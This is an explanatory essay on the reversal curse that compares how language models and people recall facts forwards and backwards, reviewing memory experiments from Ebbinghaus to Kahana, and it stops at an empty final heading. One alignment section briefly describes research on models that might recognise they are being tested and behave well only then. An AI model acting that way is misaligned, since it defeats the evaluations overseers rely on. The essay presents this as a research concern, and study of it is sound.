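# Forward and Backward Recall in People and Language Models, and What Reversal Failures Mean for Alignment

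## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Forward and backward recall are the two directions in which a person or a language model can use a fact learned in a fixed order. Suppose the fact was learned as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Answering "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" takes forward recall, from the name to the description, which is the order of the sentence. Answering "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" takes backward recall, from the description to the name. Only one person fits the description, so both answers follow from the sentence.

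*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used this pair of questions to introduce a failure in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model trained on facts in the order A then B may produce B when given A but fail to produce A when given B. A commenter on a 2023 post, also titled *The Reversal Curse*, on the linguistics blog Language Log recalled an earlier example from fiction, the sleep-teaching in *Brave New World* (1932), where a child can recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but cannot say which African river is the longest.

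When a model answers the forward question but fails the backward one, there are several possible explanations, and the wrong answer looks the same under each. Training may have left a connection from the name to the description but none in the other direction. The model may have the information it needs to answer backward, but the question doesn't bring it out. The name may have low response availability, the psychologists' term for how readily an item comes to mind as an answer, whatever the prompt. Or the model may in some sense have inferred "B is A" but not "tell us", as Berglund and colleagues put it, because language models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true.

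Under Berglund and colleagues' strict definition, a model shows the reversal curse only if, given the description, it assigns the correct name no higher probability than a name picked at random. A model that assigns the correct name a higher probability escapes the curse, even if it answers the backward question wrong. Saying that a model has the reversal curse is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that backward recall is harder than forward recall, and the difference becomes important when comparing models with people.

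### Cues, recall and storage

The cue is the item given as a prompt, and the target is the item to be produced in answer. Tereshkova's name is the cue in the forward question about her and the target in the backward question. Recall means producing the target unaided. Recognition means picking it out when it is shown, as in a multiple-choice test.

Recognition is usually easier than recall, but success at either depends on the cue, and people sometimes fail to recognize words they can recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they had twice recalled the whole list perfectly. When they then had to identify the second word of each pair in a recognition test, they missed about 10% of the words they had just recalled without error. Tulving's explanation was that the first word of the pair was a better cue for the second than the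 second word itself.

Information is stored if some cue can bring it out, and accessible to a given question if that question brings it out. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) introduced this distinction, using "available" for stored. In the experiment, 929 high-school students in the Toronto area heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words sorted into categories ("weapons: bomb, cannon"). Half of each class then wrote down the words they could recall on blank lines, while the other half had the category names printed on their sheets. The procedure was identical for both halves until the test, so they must have had the same words in memory when it began.

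The students given category names recalled more words, and on the longest list with one word per category, they recalled more than twice as many. Lucky guesses, such as "bomb" for "weapons", explain little of the difference. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from published tables of the words people tend to give for each category. Even on a list where the names helped relatively little, the gain was over ten times what guessing would have produced. They concluded that nobody can infer what is in memory from what is accessible. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of an acquaintance's name that we can't recall now but may recall later or easily recognize on a list.

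A single successful cue shows that the information is stored, but no number of failed cues can show that it isn't, because a better cue might still retrieve it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. A model that cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or may have stored it but be unable to reach it from this question (a lost key). A model with a lost key might still answer correctly when asked where the band, Oasis, first played. The paper defines both storage and knowledge by the model's behaviour, and deliberately makes the test for storage more lenient. A model has stored a fact if it reproduces the fact more often than not in at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the missing item. It knows the fact only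 if it passes all four test questions, two forward and two backward.

By that standard, a model with only forward recall has stored the fact about Oasis but does not know it. Others would say that it knows the fact but has trouble expressing it. The choice of verb matters little, but the limits of the storage test are important. Completing the original sentence from its opening shows only that a forward connection exists. It takes a separate test to find out whether the model also stores something that a cue from the end of the sentence could retrieve.

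### Weights and context

An autoregressive model, such as GPT-3 or Llama, is a language model trained to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It consists largely of a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The first stage of training, called pretraining, repeats this at each position through an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. Researchers often use it to teach a model invented facts that cannot have been in its earlier training data.

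When a model trains on the Tereshkova sentence, each adjustment makes a later word more probable given the earlier ones: "first" after "Valentina Tereshkova was the", then "woman", and so on. Nothing in the sentence requires the model to produce the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the adjustment may change the model's internal representation of A (here, the name) so that it contains information about B (the description). It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the adjustment is "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicts B from A, not on any future need to predict A from B.

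They offer this as a sketch, not a proof that one-way storage is inevitable. One statistical reason to expect the opposite is that people vary the order of their sentences, so a collection of texts that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A" than to contain B paired with some unrelated name. A learner that had picked up this regularity would treat every forward sentence as evidence for its reverse, which Berglund and colleagues call meta-learning. Next-token prediction doesn't rule this out, so whether it happens has to be tested by experiment.

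A model's weights hold what it has learned in training. Its context is the text it is given when it answers, including the question, the earlier turns of the conversation and any document the user has pasted in. Under the forum post in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues presented their paper, one commenter objected to saying that a model "read" its training texts. "Training updated the model on them" is more exact, because the model keeps only the altered weights, while people often remember having read something.

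The distinction matters because models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that even small versions of GPT-3 answered almost without error when given "A is B" in the context and asked about B. The models can therefore make the inference, but they have trouble with facts held only in their weights. Because of this, a careless test can miss the failure. If Tereshkova's name has come up earlier in the conversation, the model can copy it from there, so a tester has to ask the forward and backward questions in separate conversations. Tests on people need the same precaution, since answering one question reveals the answer to the other.

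Out-of-context reasoning is the general term for drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) originally defined it as what a model does when a training document influences its response to a prompt, and seeing the connection between the two takes real understanding of both. In the paper's main example, one set of training texts states that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and another states that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt asks how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. To reply in German, the model must combine the two facts from training.

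Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, emphasizes that the model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context. For example, a model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born has presumably worked out that the year was 1989 without writing it down. Reversal is close to the shortest possible inference of this kind, with one premise and one step.

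### Three readings of the failure

Most of the dispute is over what the failure shows about the model. One reading is that the model lacks a unified world model, an internal representation of things and their relations that it can use from any starting point, however the question is worded. A commenter under the forum post had expected training to compress a sentence about Tom Cruise's mother into an abstract link between two names, which the model could then express in many ways. The commenter took the failure to suggest that models are closer to "stochastic parrots", which string phrases together without grasping them, or else that their world models are very alien. Another commenter compared the model to a database that stores a family's address separately in every member's record. The copies may all be correct, but they aren't linked. If models store facts this way, reversal should be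 only one of many rewordings that cause them to fail.

Others see the failure as ordinary associative memory. A forum post titled *The "Reversal Curse"*, whose subtitle says readers "still aren't antropomorphising enough", calls it "a normal artefact of saliency, known in humans as associative recall asymmetry". The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) likewise treats it as a problem of looking facts up, and its author reports searching memory in much the same way, by recalling contextual clues until one leads to the fact. One of the paper's authors guessed in the forum discussion that people also learn in one direction, and that they can recall some facts both ways because they rehearsed them both ways ("casa, house, casa, house"). Introspection is weak support for this reading, which needs evidence that people fail in a similar way when they learn similar material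 under similar conditions.

A third group accepts that the failure is real but doubts that it matters much in practice. Many facts appear in both orders somewhere in the training texts, and few people ever ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is (Tom Cruise). One commenter argued that if a system performs just as well despite falling short of a logical ideal, the ideal may be questionable. An author replied that new or underrated findings, which a model would need for original research, are poorly represented in training texts.

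These readings can overlap. A failure could be a normal product of associative memory and still fool someone who was testing for dangerous knowledge.

### When the failure would matter for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and much of it depends on testing models before anyone relies on them. The reversal curse matters for alignment if it misleads testers about what a model knows, what it believes about itself or what training has taught it. A tester who asks for a fact in the direction the model can't recall may conclude that the model doesn't know it, even though another question would bring it out. Testers may also overestimate a model's understanding if they ask only in the direction that works, because the model can't use that understanding in the other direction.

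Recall matters more when the knowledge concerns the model's own situation. *Taken out of context* is about models that can tell whether they are being tested and might behave well only during the test. What such a model needs to know may come from research papers in its training texts, in which case the prompt would not reveal it. The model would also have to apply the knowledge to itself. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A model given an unlabelled test must similarly connect what it has read to its own situation. If the papers it learned from gave the test's name before the description, getting from the description to the name requires backward recall.

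Asking the model directly may not solve this problem. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word in documents written by people, not for describing itself accurately. Later training does reward accurate self-description, but it is unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires at that stage.

Calling the model's behaviour a failure assumes a standard, which in the founding paper is human performance. Berglund and colleagues open by claiming that anyone who learns the Tereshkova fact can also answer the backward question, "such a basic form of generalization that it seems trivial", but they did not test this. They later observe that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and they leave open whether humans suffer from some form of the curse, adding that they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models. People recall arbitrary word pairs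 about equally well in both directions, which, as Popov et al. (2019) note, would fit either one shared link or two equally strong ones. Human asymmetries appear mainly in sequences, in well-practised material and where the two items differ in kind. The alphabet is a poor guide to how people recall the Tereshkova fact because it is a very well-practised sequence. A sentence about a cosmonaut, read once in a newspaper, is neither a sequence nor well practised, although it does join two different kinds of item, a name and a description.

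## Human recall of word pairs

The belief that people recall things more easily forwards than backwards is about as old as experimental research on memory, and it was first about sequences. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus presented it as part of the undisputed law that ideas occurring together bring each other back, "with greater ease in the direction of the original succession". To measure the difference, Ebbinghaus memorized series of sixteen nonsense syllables and learned the same syllables in reverse order a day later. Learning the reversed series took about 12% less time than learning the originals had, while relearning a series in its original order saved about a third. The backward connections therefore existed but were much weaker than the forward ones.

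Ebbinghaus expected recall of pairs to differ from recall of long series. In a long series, each syllable brings its successor to mind more easily than its predecessor, so the series never comes to mind in reverse order by itself. The second item of a pair has no successor, so with enough repetition it will bring to mind the first item, the only one it has any tendency to evoke. This explains why people might answer a backward question about a pair correctly, but it doesn't predict that backward recall will be as good as forward recall. For the next half-century, few psychologists thought that it was.

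Kahana notes in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002) that the belief in directional associations fitted stimulus-response psychology well. On that view, learning the pair "absence, hollow" means forming a habit of answering "hollow" to "absence". A link from "hollow" back to "absence" would be a second habit, which practice might strengthen less or not at all. This is the hypothesis of independent associations. The Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive and remember organized wholes, proposed the opposing hypothesis of associative symmetry, in which memory stores the pair as one unit and either word can bring back the whole unit.

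### The experiments of the 1950s and 1960s

A common laboratory procedure, the anticipation method, unintentionally favoured forward recall. The learner sees the first word of each pair and has to say the second before the experimenter reveals it, repeating the list many times. The learner therefore practises saying the second words, which a forward test requires, but only reads the first words, which a backward test requires. In 1962 Asch and Ebenholtz argued that this difference in response availability explained the forward advantage in earlier studies, so the links themselves could be equally strong in both directions.

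Their own evidence for equality was weak. As Kahana points out, the critical experiment had twelve people learning eight pairs of nonsense syllables each. With recall near one half, a score based on those 96 answers has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest forward advantage. Presentation was also slow, with three seconds for the first syllable and three more for the pair. Participants had time to rehearse the syllables in both directions, which would also teach the backward link.

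Murdock's experiments of 1962 to 1966 were a better test. Murdock dropped the anticipation method and the nonsense syllables. He showed people a short list of word pairs in a single study trial, then tested them with one word of each pair as the cue. Because nobody had produced the second words before the test, forward recall had no advantage from practice. Forward and backward recall were nearly identical, regardless of the pair's position in the list, the delay before the test, or whether people had seen the pair once, twice or three times.

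Mandler, Rabinowitz and Simon also found equal forward and backward recall in 1981. When they asked people to recall the words without cues, people were far more likely to recall both members of a pair than only one. This result is expected if people store each pair as a single unit, although two strong links between the words would also produce it.

Horowitz and colleagues pursued the availability argument in 1964 and 1966, and found that forward and backward recall were equal only when both words of a pair were equally available. Words can be made equally available with a double-function list, in which a word is the second member of one pair and the first member of another (A–B, B–C, C–D), so the learner has to both produce it as an answer and respond to it as a cue. After people had studied such lists, they were asked for two free associations to each word. Recall was symmetric for pairs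 in which both words had a double function, but asymmetric for pairs at the ends of the chain, where only one word did. In a control list of ordinary pairs, forward recall was easier.

*Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* (1965) reported the opposite result from the same kind of list. Backward recall was significantly poorer than forward recall. The same words served as first and second words in the pairs, so unequal availability could not be the cause. The paper presented this as strong evidence against Asch and Ebenholtz.

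In double-function lists, however, a learner who has practised answering B with C must suppress C when a backward question shows B and asks for A. The forward question about the same pair shows A and asks for B, which is the answer the learner has practised. Horowitz and colleagues may have found a different result because they asked for two associations to each word, so learners could give both A and C.

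Ekstrand reviewed the literature in 1966 and concluded that psychologists had drastically overestimated the difference between forward and backward learning, writing that "if symmetry is not the rule, asymmetry will be very small". Ekstrand reached this conclusion even though, according to Kahana, many of the reviewed studies used the anticipation method and drew the first and second words from different kinds of material, two conditions that later work showed consistently produce asymmetry.

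### Why equal averages cannot decide

Equal forward and backward scores are consistent with both associative symmetry and independent associations, as Wolford pointed out in 1971. If studying a pair creates separate forward and backward links that are equally strong on average, people will recall as many words in one direction as in the other. To distinguish the hypotheses, an experimenter has to test whether people succeed on the same pairs in both directions.

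Suppose a student learns twenty pairs and answers both a forward and a backward question about each. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Result for a pair | Mostly the same pairs | Unrelated successes |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both tests (*a*) | 8 | 5 |
| Right on the first test only (*b*) | 2 | 5 |
| Right on the second test only (*c*) | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong on both tests (*d*) | 8 | 5 |
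| Score on the first test | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Score on the second test | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The scores are the same in both columns, but in the left column, a student who answers the forward question correctly will probably answer the backward one correctly too. In the right column, success in one direction does not help predict success in the other.

Yule's Q is a measure of this agreement. Its formula is

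Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

For the left column, *ad* is 8 × 8 = 64 and *bc* is 2 × 2 = 4, so Q is 60/68, or about .88. For the right column, both products are 25, so Q is 0. Q ranges from −1, when success on one test guarantees failure on the other, to +1.

Q differs from the percentage of agreement, which is 80% in the left column because the two tests agree on sixteen of the twenty pairs. Q is also 1 whenever either *b* or *c* is zero and the other cells are not, so a student who gained several pairs on the second test and lost none would have a Q of 1 even though the two sets of answers differed.

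A correlation across people would not answer the question, because people with good memories tend to do well in both directions however the pairs are linked. A correlation across words has a similar weakness, so the table has to count each person's results on each pair.

### Kahana's experiment

Kahana ran this test with fifteen students at Brandeis University, who each worked through six lists in an hour. Each list had twelve random pairs of nouns. Each pair appeared on the screen for two seconds, and the student read it aloud from left to right. Four pairs appeared once, four three times and four five times, in a random order that never showed the same pair twice in a row.

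After studying the list, the student compared pairs of visual patterns until they had made thirty correct judgements in a row, so that no word pair was still fresh in memory when the test began. In the first test, the student saw one word from each pair as a cue and either said the missing word or "pass". Half of the cues were first words and half were second words. After another round of pattern comparisons, the student took a second test on all twelve pairs. Half of the pairs had the same cue as before, and in the other half the cue and target were swapped.

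On the first test, students recalled .569 of the targets forward and .565 backward. Repetition raised both scores by about the same amount:

| Times the pair appeared | Forward recall | Backward recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .329 | .336 |
| 3 | .648 | .644 |
| 5 | .732 | .718 |

Even after a single two-second look at each pair, students could answer a third of the backward questions. They would have scored close to zero if their memory held only forward links, or if they had the reversal curse in Berglund and colleagues' strict sense, where the right word is no more likely than a random one.

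The new evidence came from comparing the two tests, where Q averaged .88 across students for pairs that had the same cue both times and .91 for pairs that changed direction. If the links were independent, changing direction should have lowered Q sharply, and under the strongest version of the hypothesis Q should have fallen to zero. Pooling all the students' answers into one table gives higher values, .99 for the same direction and .97 for opposite directions, but pooling is known to inflate Q.

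The same-direction pairs make the result convincing, because several things besides direction affect how well two tests agree. A student who pays attention to only some pairs will remember those better in both directions, which raises the agreement even if the forward and backward links are separate. A lapse of attention during one of the tests lowers it. The first test also teaches the student something before the second. Kahana therefore relied less on the size of Q than on the comparison between conditions. He also checked pairs that had appeared only once, where uneven attention should matter most. Q was .94 for the same direction and .96 for opposite directions, so changing direction again made no visible difference.

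Values this high are unusual for two successive memory tests. When people first recognize a word in a list and later recall it from its partner, Q is typically around .55. When they learn two different partners for the same word and then try to recall each, Q is close to zero.

Students did, however, do somewhat better on the second test when it repeated the direction of the first. Kahana attributes this to what they learned from their first answers. Response availability would explain it, since the answer to a repeated question is a word the student may have said on the first test a few minutes earlier, while the answer to a reversed question appeared there only as a cue.

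Kahana concluded that the debate seemed to be settled in favour of associative symmetry. The data support a slightly weaker claim, also stated in the article, that associations are either symmetric or separate with highly correlated strengths. Separate forward and backward links would produce the same results if every moment of study strengthened both together. The experiment does rule out the possibility that people learn the two directions independently.

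Later studies have repeated the finding with word pairs and object-location pairs, but it does not extend easily to longer material. *Linking Associative and Serial List Memory* (Caplan, Glaholt and McIntosh, 2006) found that forward and backward recall were highly correlated for pairs but less so for lists of only three words.

### Where asymmetries appear

Differences between forward and backward recall of word pairs are mostly small, under ten percentage points according to Kahana, and have several causes. The best established is practice at producing only one of the two words. In 1974, Levy and Nevill tried to avoid this practice effect by using letters and digits, reasoning that practice could hardly make such familiar items easier to recall. They still found a forward advantage after training with the anticipation method. But other experiments have shown that producing an item improves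 memory for it more when the item is familiar, so using letters and digits may have strengthened the practice effect.

A different asymmetry appears when the two words are of different types. In 1969 Lockhart found that nouns were better cues than adjectives, and that concrete nouns were better cues than abstract ones. The order in which people studied the words had no effect. In 1977 Bartling and Thompson confirmed that nouns were better cues than adjectives, and found that recall was symmetric for pairs of two nouns or two adjectives.

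This matters for the comparison with language models because a fact such as the one about Tereshkova joins a name to a description. If one of the two is a better cue for people, it should be better whichever came first in the sentence. An experimenter who tested only sentences beginning with the name could easily mistake this difference between cues for an effect of order.

An asymmetry of this kind does not show that memory holds two separate links. Suppose "slender" already reminds someone of five other words and "command" of only two. Even if study has joined the pair into one unit, "slender" will be the worse cue because it brings up more competing words. Kahana's simulations of symmetric memories produced this pattern. A shared link can also make recall easier in the order of study if the first word changes how people understand the second. Someone who studies "river, bank" stores a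 link between a river and its edge, but "bank" alone may later suggest money.

Such a shift in meaning is one possible explanation for a result that Wollen, Fox and Lowry published in 1970. Two groups studied word pairs at a fast one pair per second, reading them aloud so that they had little chance to rehearse silently. Study and test alternated, with one group taking only forward tests and the other only backward tests. Partway through learning, the forward group recalled more, though the backward group was recalling words too. Neither the anticipation method nor a difference in kind between the words can explain the forward group's advantage.

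Very long practice has a clearer effect, at least on speed. In a 1970 experiment by Waugh, people learned a double-function list until they reached a set standard, then answered forward questions for fifteen more rounds and backward questions for another fifteen. Their forward answers became faster over the first five or six rounds. When the questions changed direction, response times rose almost to where they had started, so the forward practice had made people hardly any faster at answering backward.

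Waugh suggested that the association in memory may stay symmetric while people become better at answering in one direction than the other. That would fit the alphabet, which people know well but recite slowly in reverse. The interpretation is somewhat uncertain, though, because each backward cue in the double-function list also cued a different, highly practised forward answer.

### Words that already belong together

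Random pairs like "baker, mountain" are convenient for experiments, but outside the laboratory people mostly learn connections between things that are already related. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically* that memory uses a single link for unrelated words and separate links for related ones.

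Caplan, Boulton and Gagné found a hint of this in 2014, when they tested compound words such as "rosebud" split into their parts. Results on the two tests agreed less when the direction changed between them. But "rosebud" is an existing word and "budrose" is not, so people may have been remembering the compound instead of forming an association. Lower agreement is also ambiguous, because competition between words during the test can reduce it even when the links are symmetric.

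Popov and colleagues therefore tested whether practice in one direction improved recall in the other. Participants studied thirty related pairs, such as "teacher, classroom", mixed with thirty unrelated ones. They then took a series of tests on all sixty pairs, alternating between forward and backward recall and starting with forward. After each answer, they saw the correct pair again. If both directions use one link, practice on a forward test should improve scores on the backward test that follows, and scores should rise with every test. If each direction has its own link, scores should rise only on every other test, with no gain from the first to the second but a gain from the second to the third.

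The analysis of the first experiment covered 32 people over as many as eight tests. For unrelated pairs, people were ten percentage points more accurate and 70 milliseconds faster on the backward tests than on the forward tests before them. For related pairs, they were three points more accurate but 40 milliseconds slower, and neither difference was statistically significant.

This experiment used each person or place in up to two pairs, so the pairs could have competed with each other in memory. The second experiment, with thirty people and six tests, gave every word only one partner and used a wider range of relations, such as "bird, flock". Scores improved from forward to backward tests by thirteen points for unrelated pairs and by two points for related pairs, though the two-point improvement was not significant.

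In the second experiment, accuracy on unrelated pairs rose by 24 points between the first test and the second, while accuracy on related pairs rose by three. People already remembered the related pairs well, but limited room for improvement is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because accuracy on those pairs rose by another nine points on the third test, when the questions returned to the original direction. Practice in the other direction had not produced that improvement. A few unusual pairs don't explain the pattern either, since 93% of the related pairs gained less than the average unrelated pair.

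Popov and colleagues suggest that a relation between the words matters because people may merge related words into a single concept that depends on their order. For example, reversing "forest hunter" changes the concept from a person to a place. Alternatively, people may store the relation along with the words, and "X works in Y" is a different relation from "Y is the workplace of X". The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

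The case for separate links also has a gap. Everyone started with a forward test, and no group took all of its tests in one direction. If backward questions about related pairs were slightly harder from the start, that difficulty could have cancelled out the benefit of the earlier forward practice and produced the same staircase pattern. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that testing a group in only one direction would strengthen their conclusion, but they don't consider it essential.

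Even if they are right, their result is not a human version of the reversal curse. People scored about the same on the first forward and backward tests of related pairs, so studying the pairs initially must have given them access in both directions. The benefit of later practice did not carry over to the other direction, which is still a reason for students to practise recalling facts in both directions.

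### What the learners knew about the test

The study conditions in Kahana's experiment favoured backward recall. Both words were on the screen together, and although the students read them aloud from left to right, they could look back at the first word after reading the second. They also knew that either word could be the cue, and after the first list they had experience of both kinds of question. Kahana acknowledges that forward and backward associations might be asymmetric in other situations.

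How much these conditions contributed is uncertain. Kahana reports that earlier studies found equal forward and backward recall even when experimenters took great care to make people study the two words one after the other, so seeing the words together cannot be the whole explanation. After the first round, the backward group in Wollen, Fox and Lowry's experiment had good reason to expect backward questions, yet they still fell behind for a time. They lacked the opportunity to rehearse, which suggests that some of the symmetry in slower experiments comes from what people do with the pair while they study it.

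During fine-tuning, a language model gets no comparable opportunity, because it is trained only to predict later words from earlier ones. A closer human comparison would be people who practise in one direction only and have no reason to expect a test in the other.

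## Human recall of sequences, names and vocabulary

Once a list has more than two items, people no longer recall it equally well in both directions. The difference takes several forms and appears even when people are not asked to recall in a particular direction.

### Choosing the next word in free recall

In free recall, people study a list of words one at a time and then say as many as they can in any order. Researchers look at which word follows which. If the list contained "absence, hollow, pupil", saying "pupil" straight after "hollow" has a lag of +1, and saying "absence" instead has a lag of −1.

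Researchers usually divide the number of steps people took at each lag by the number of opportunities they had to take one, as Kahana, Howard and Polyn (2008) describe in *Associative Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*. Raw counts would be misleading because many steps are impossible. Someone who has just recalled the last word of the list cannot go forward, and someone who has already said "absence" has no reason to repeat it.

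Suppose the list is "absence, hollow, pupil, river, candle", and someone recalls "hollow, pupil, absence, candle".

| Step | Lag taken | Lags that were possible |
|---|---|---|
| hollow to pupil | +1 | −1, +1, +2, +3 |
| pupil to absence | −2 | −2, +1, +2 |
| absence to candle | +4 | +3, +4 |

This person had two opportunities for a lag of +1 and took one, so the probability is 1/2. They had one opportunity for a lag of −1 and did not take it, so the probability is 0. A real analysis pools many lists.

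*Associative retrieval processes in free recall* (Kahana, 1996) analysed six data sets from experiments published between 1962 and 1978. People heard or read lists of 20 to 40 words, at half a second to five seconds per word. In all six data sets, after recalling a word, people were about twice as likely to recall the word that had followed it in the list as the word that had preceded it. They also recalled the following word faster. These averages exclude the first three words recalled, which often come from the end of the list, but a closer analysis of one data set showed the forward advantage at every point in recall. Kahana and colleagues later found the same forward bias in data from twenty experimental conditions.

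Asch and Ebenholtz had missed it in 1962. They found no significant difference between the total numbers of forward and backward steps, and concluded that the order of recall had little to do with the order of study. But their totals included steps of every length. Late in recall, people make long jumps about equally often in both directions, which can hide a difference between forward and backward steps to immediate neighbours.

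Order of study is the best explanation for the forward bias. Response availability can't account for it, because each word in the middle of a list follows one word and precedes another. The bias also doesn't seem to depend on rehearsing neighbouring words together. *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context* (Howard and Kahana, 2001) reports that it persisted when people did 16 seconds of demanding arithmetic between words. The paper attributes the bias to the mental context that comes back with a recalled word, and develops this idea into the temporal context model.

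The two-to-one ratio measures a preference for forward recall. After "hollow", both "absence" and "pupil" are acceptable, and a person who says "pupil" may also be able to say what came before. The links behind the preference may also be less unequal than the ratio suggests. Kahana tried to reproduce the data with SAM (search of associative memory), a computer model in which the links between words are equally strong in both directions, but it produced no forward advantage. A revised version fitted much better, with backward links about two-thirds as strong as forward ones during study (.420 against .626). Kahana had also changed three other features of the model, so the unequal links may not account for all of the improvement. Still, people could show a strong forward preference without lacking backward links.

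### Asking for a neighbour in a list

In *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists*, Kahana and Caplan (2002) gave people a word from a list they had studied and asked them for the next or previous one. They found a forward advantage with both three-word lists and longer serial lists. The longer lists had 19 words, and people learned them until they could recite them perfectly. People were more accurate and faster when asked for the next word than when asked for the previous one. Kahana and Caplan took this as a sign that memory for sequences works differently from memory for pairs.

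The difference between forward and backward recall of triples may have a simpler explanation. If the words are A, B and C, the forward questions ask for B or C, while the backward questions ask for A or B. Caplan and colleagues noticed that accuracy depended on which word people had to produce, whatever the cue. People did best when the answer was C and worst when it was A. When the answer was B, it made little difference whether the cue was A or C.

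The forward advantage in triples therefore looks like a difference in response availability. People saw each triple several times, and Caplan and colleagues suggest that on later viewings people recognized A and silently anticipated the rest, which gave them practice at producing B and C but not A. The words also appeared from left to right on the screen during both study and test, and people may have used these positions to find the answer.

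Caplan and colleagues' experiments removed both features. In the first, 42 people studied lists of 18 nouns, arranged as nine pairs or six triples. Each noun appeared once, alone, in the centre of the screen, for just under two seconds. After doing some arithmetic, people answered questions about the neighbours of particular words. Forward and backward recall were about equally accurate and equally fast, even for triples. In a second experiment, 50 people studied lists that mixed pairs with triples, and again neither direction had an overall advantage. The occasional differences favoured forward recall in some conditions and backward recall in others. So studying a sequence once does not always produce a forward advantage when the experimenter chooses the question.

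Caplan and colleagues tested each person twice on the same two words and used Yule's Q to measure how well the answers agreed, as in Kahana's experiment with pairs. For pairs, Q was slightly but reliably lower when the direction changed between tests than when it stayed the same, which qualifies Kahana's finding of no visible difference. The drop was larger for triples than for pairs, by 2.8 standard errors for the first two words and 3.5 for the last two. Response times showed a similar pattern. For the 19-word lists, forward and backward answers agreed only moderately.

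In the second experiment, the difference between pairs and triples appeared only among participants who didn't know in advance which kind of group they would study next. For the half who did know, changing direction lowered agreement by similar amounts for both. Caplan and colleagues suspect that the advance notice led people to try different ways of studying and left them with a less clear sense of which words belonged together.

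As with compound words such as "rosebud", competition between words could explain the lower agreement. Someone asked which word follows the fifth in a long list may wrongly give the fourth, while someone asked which word precedes the sixth may wrongly give the seventh. Both questions depend on the connection between the fifth and sixth words, but they have different competitors, so one can fail where the other succeeds. A pair has no third word to compete. In the first experiment, 411 of the 1,739 wrong words people gave were the remaining word of the triple. A computer simulation that stored pairs and triples in the same way also produced lower agreement for triples, simply because the third word competed.

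### Practice and the alphabet

Repetition seems to strengthen the forward bias. Klein, Addis and Kahana found in 2005 that the bias grew as people studied and recalled lists over several trials, and *An Account of Associative Learning in Memory Recall* tries to explain this result. The alphabet is an extreme case, since people learn it as children and keep reciting it in one direction for the rest of their lives.

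In 1983 Klahr, Chase and Lovelace studied how long people take to name the letter before or after a given letter. They proposed that people store the alphabet in chunks of a few letters, and answer by finding the right chunk and then going through its letters from the beginning. If H, I, J and K formed one chunk, people should answer quickly for H, slowly for K, and faster again for L, which starts the next chunk. Answers should also get gradually slower overall through the alphabet, because later chunks take longer to find.

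In *Alphabetic Search*, Scharroo, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (1994) reanalysed the 1983 data and did not find the sawtooth. Averaging across people might have hidden it, since two people could divide the alphabet in different places, so they repeated the experiment and examined each person's times separately, but still found no sawtooth. They concluded that people go directly to the letter in the question, and that the time to reach its neighbour depends on how strongly the two letters are associated.

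The two accounts explain backward recall differently. If people search a chunk from its beginning, they can find the letter before K by running through H, I and J, without any link from K back to J. If Scharroo and colleagues are right, people can follow a link from K to J, though it may be weaker than the link from J to K. People can answer correctly either way, so accuracy alone cannot show which method they used.

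The alphabet is plausibly hard to recite backwards because people practice it mostly forwards. Response availability is an unlikely reason, since J answers both "What comes after I?" and "What comes before K?", and people have said it equally often whichever question they face. Waugh's experiment also supports the practice explanation, because long forward practice hardly sped up backward answers.

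### Rebuilding a backward answer

Recall of shorter lists provides evidence that people use forward recall to answer backward. In *Forward and Backward Recall*, people memorized four to six words and typed them in forward or backward order. They learned which order to use only after studying the list, so they couldn't prepare for one direction. In forward recall, the first word took longest and the rest came at a fairly steady pace. Backward recall was slower, and people slowed down at first and then became steadily faster.

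The paper proposes that people repeatedly run through the list forwards in silence. Given A, B, C, D and E, they might say E, then run from A to D to find the next answer, then from A to C, and so on. Each run is shorter than the last, which would explain why recall speeds up. The slowdown near the start of recall would make sense if E, the most recent word, came to mind without a run.

Given enough time, a person can therefore answer a backward question correctly using only forward connections. Experiments and everyday tests that record accuracy but not speed will miss this. For example, someone who takes several seconds to name the month before August may have recited the months from January.

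Rebuilding also needs a place to start. The alphabet begins at A and the months at January, but no first item leads to Valentina Tereshkova when someone asks who the first woman in space was. A person who cannot recall the name directly could think of astronauts and check what they know about each, ruling out Sally Ride, for example, because she was the first American woman in space. This works only if Tereshkova's name comes to mind, which is a matter of response availability.

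### Vocabulary in both directions

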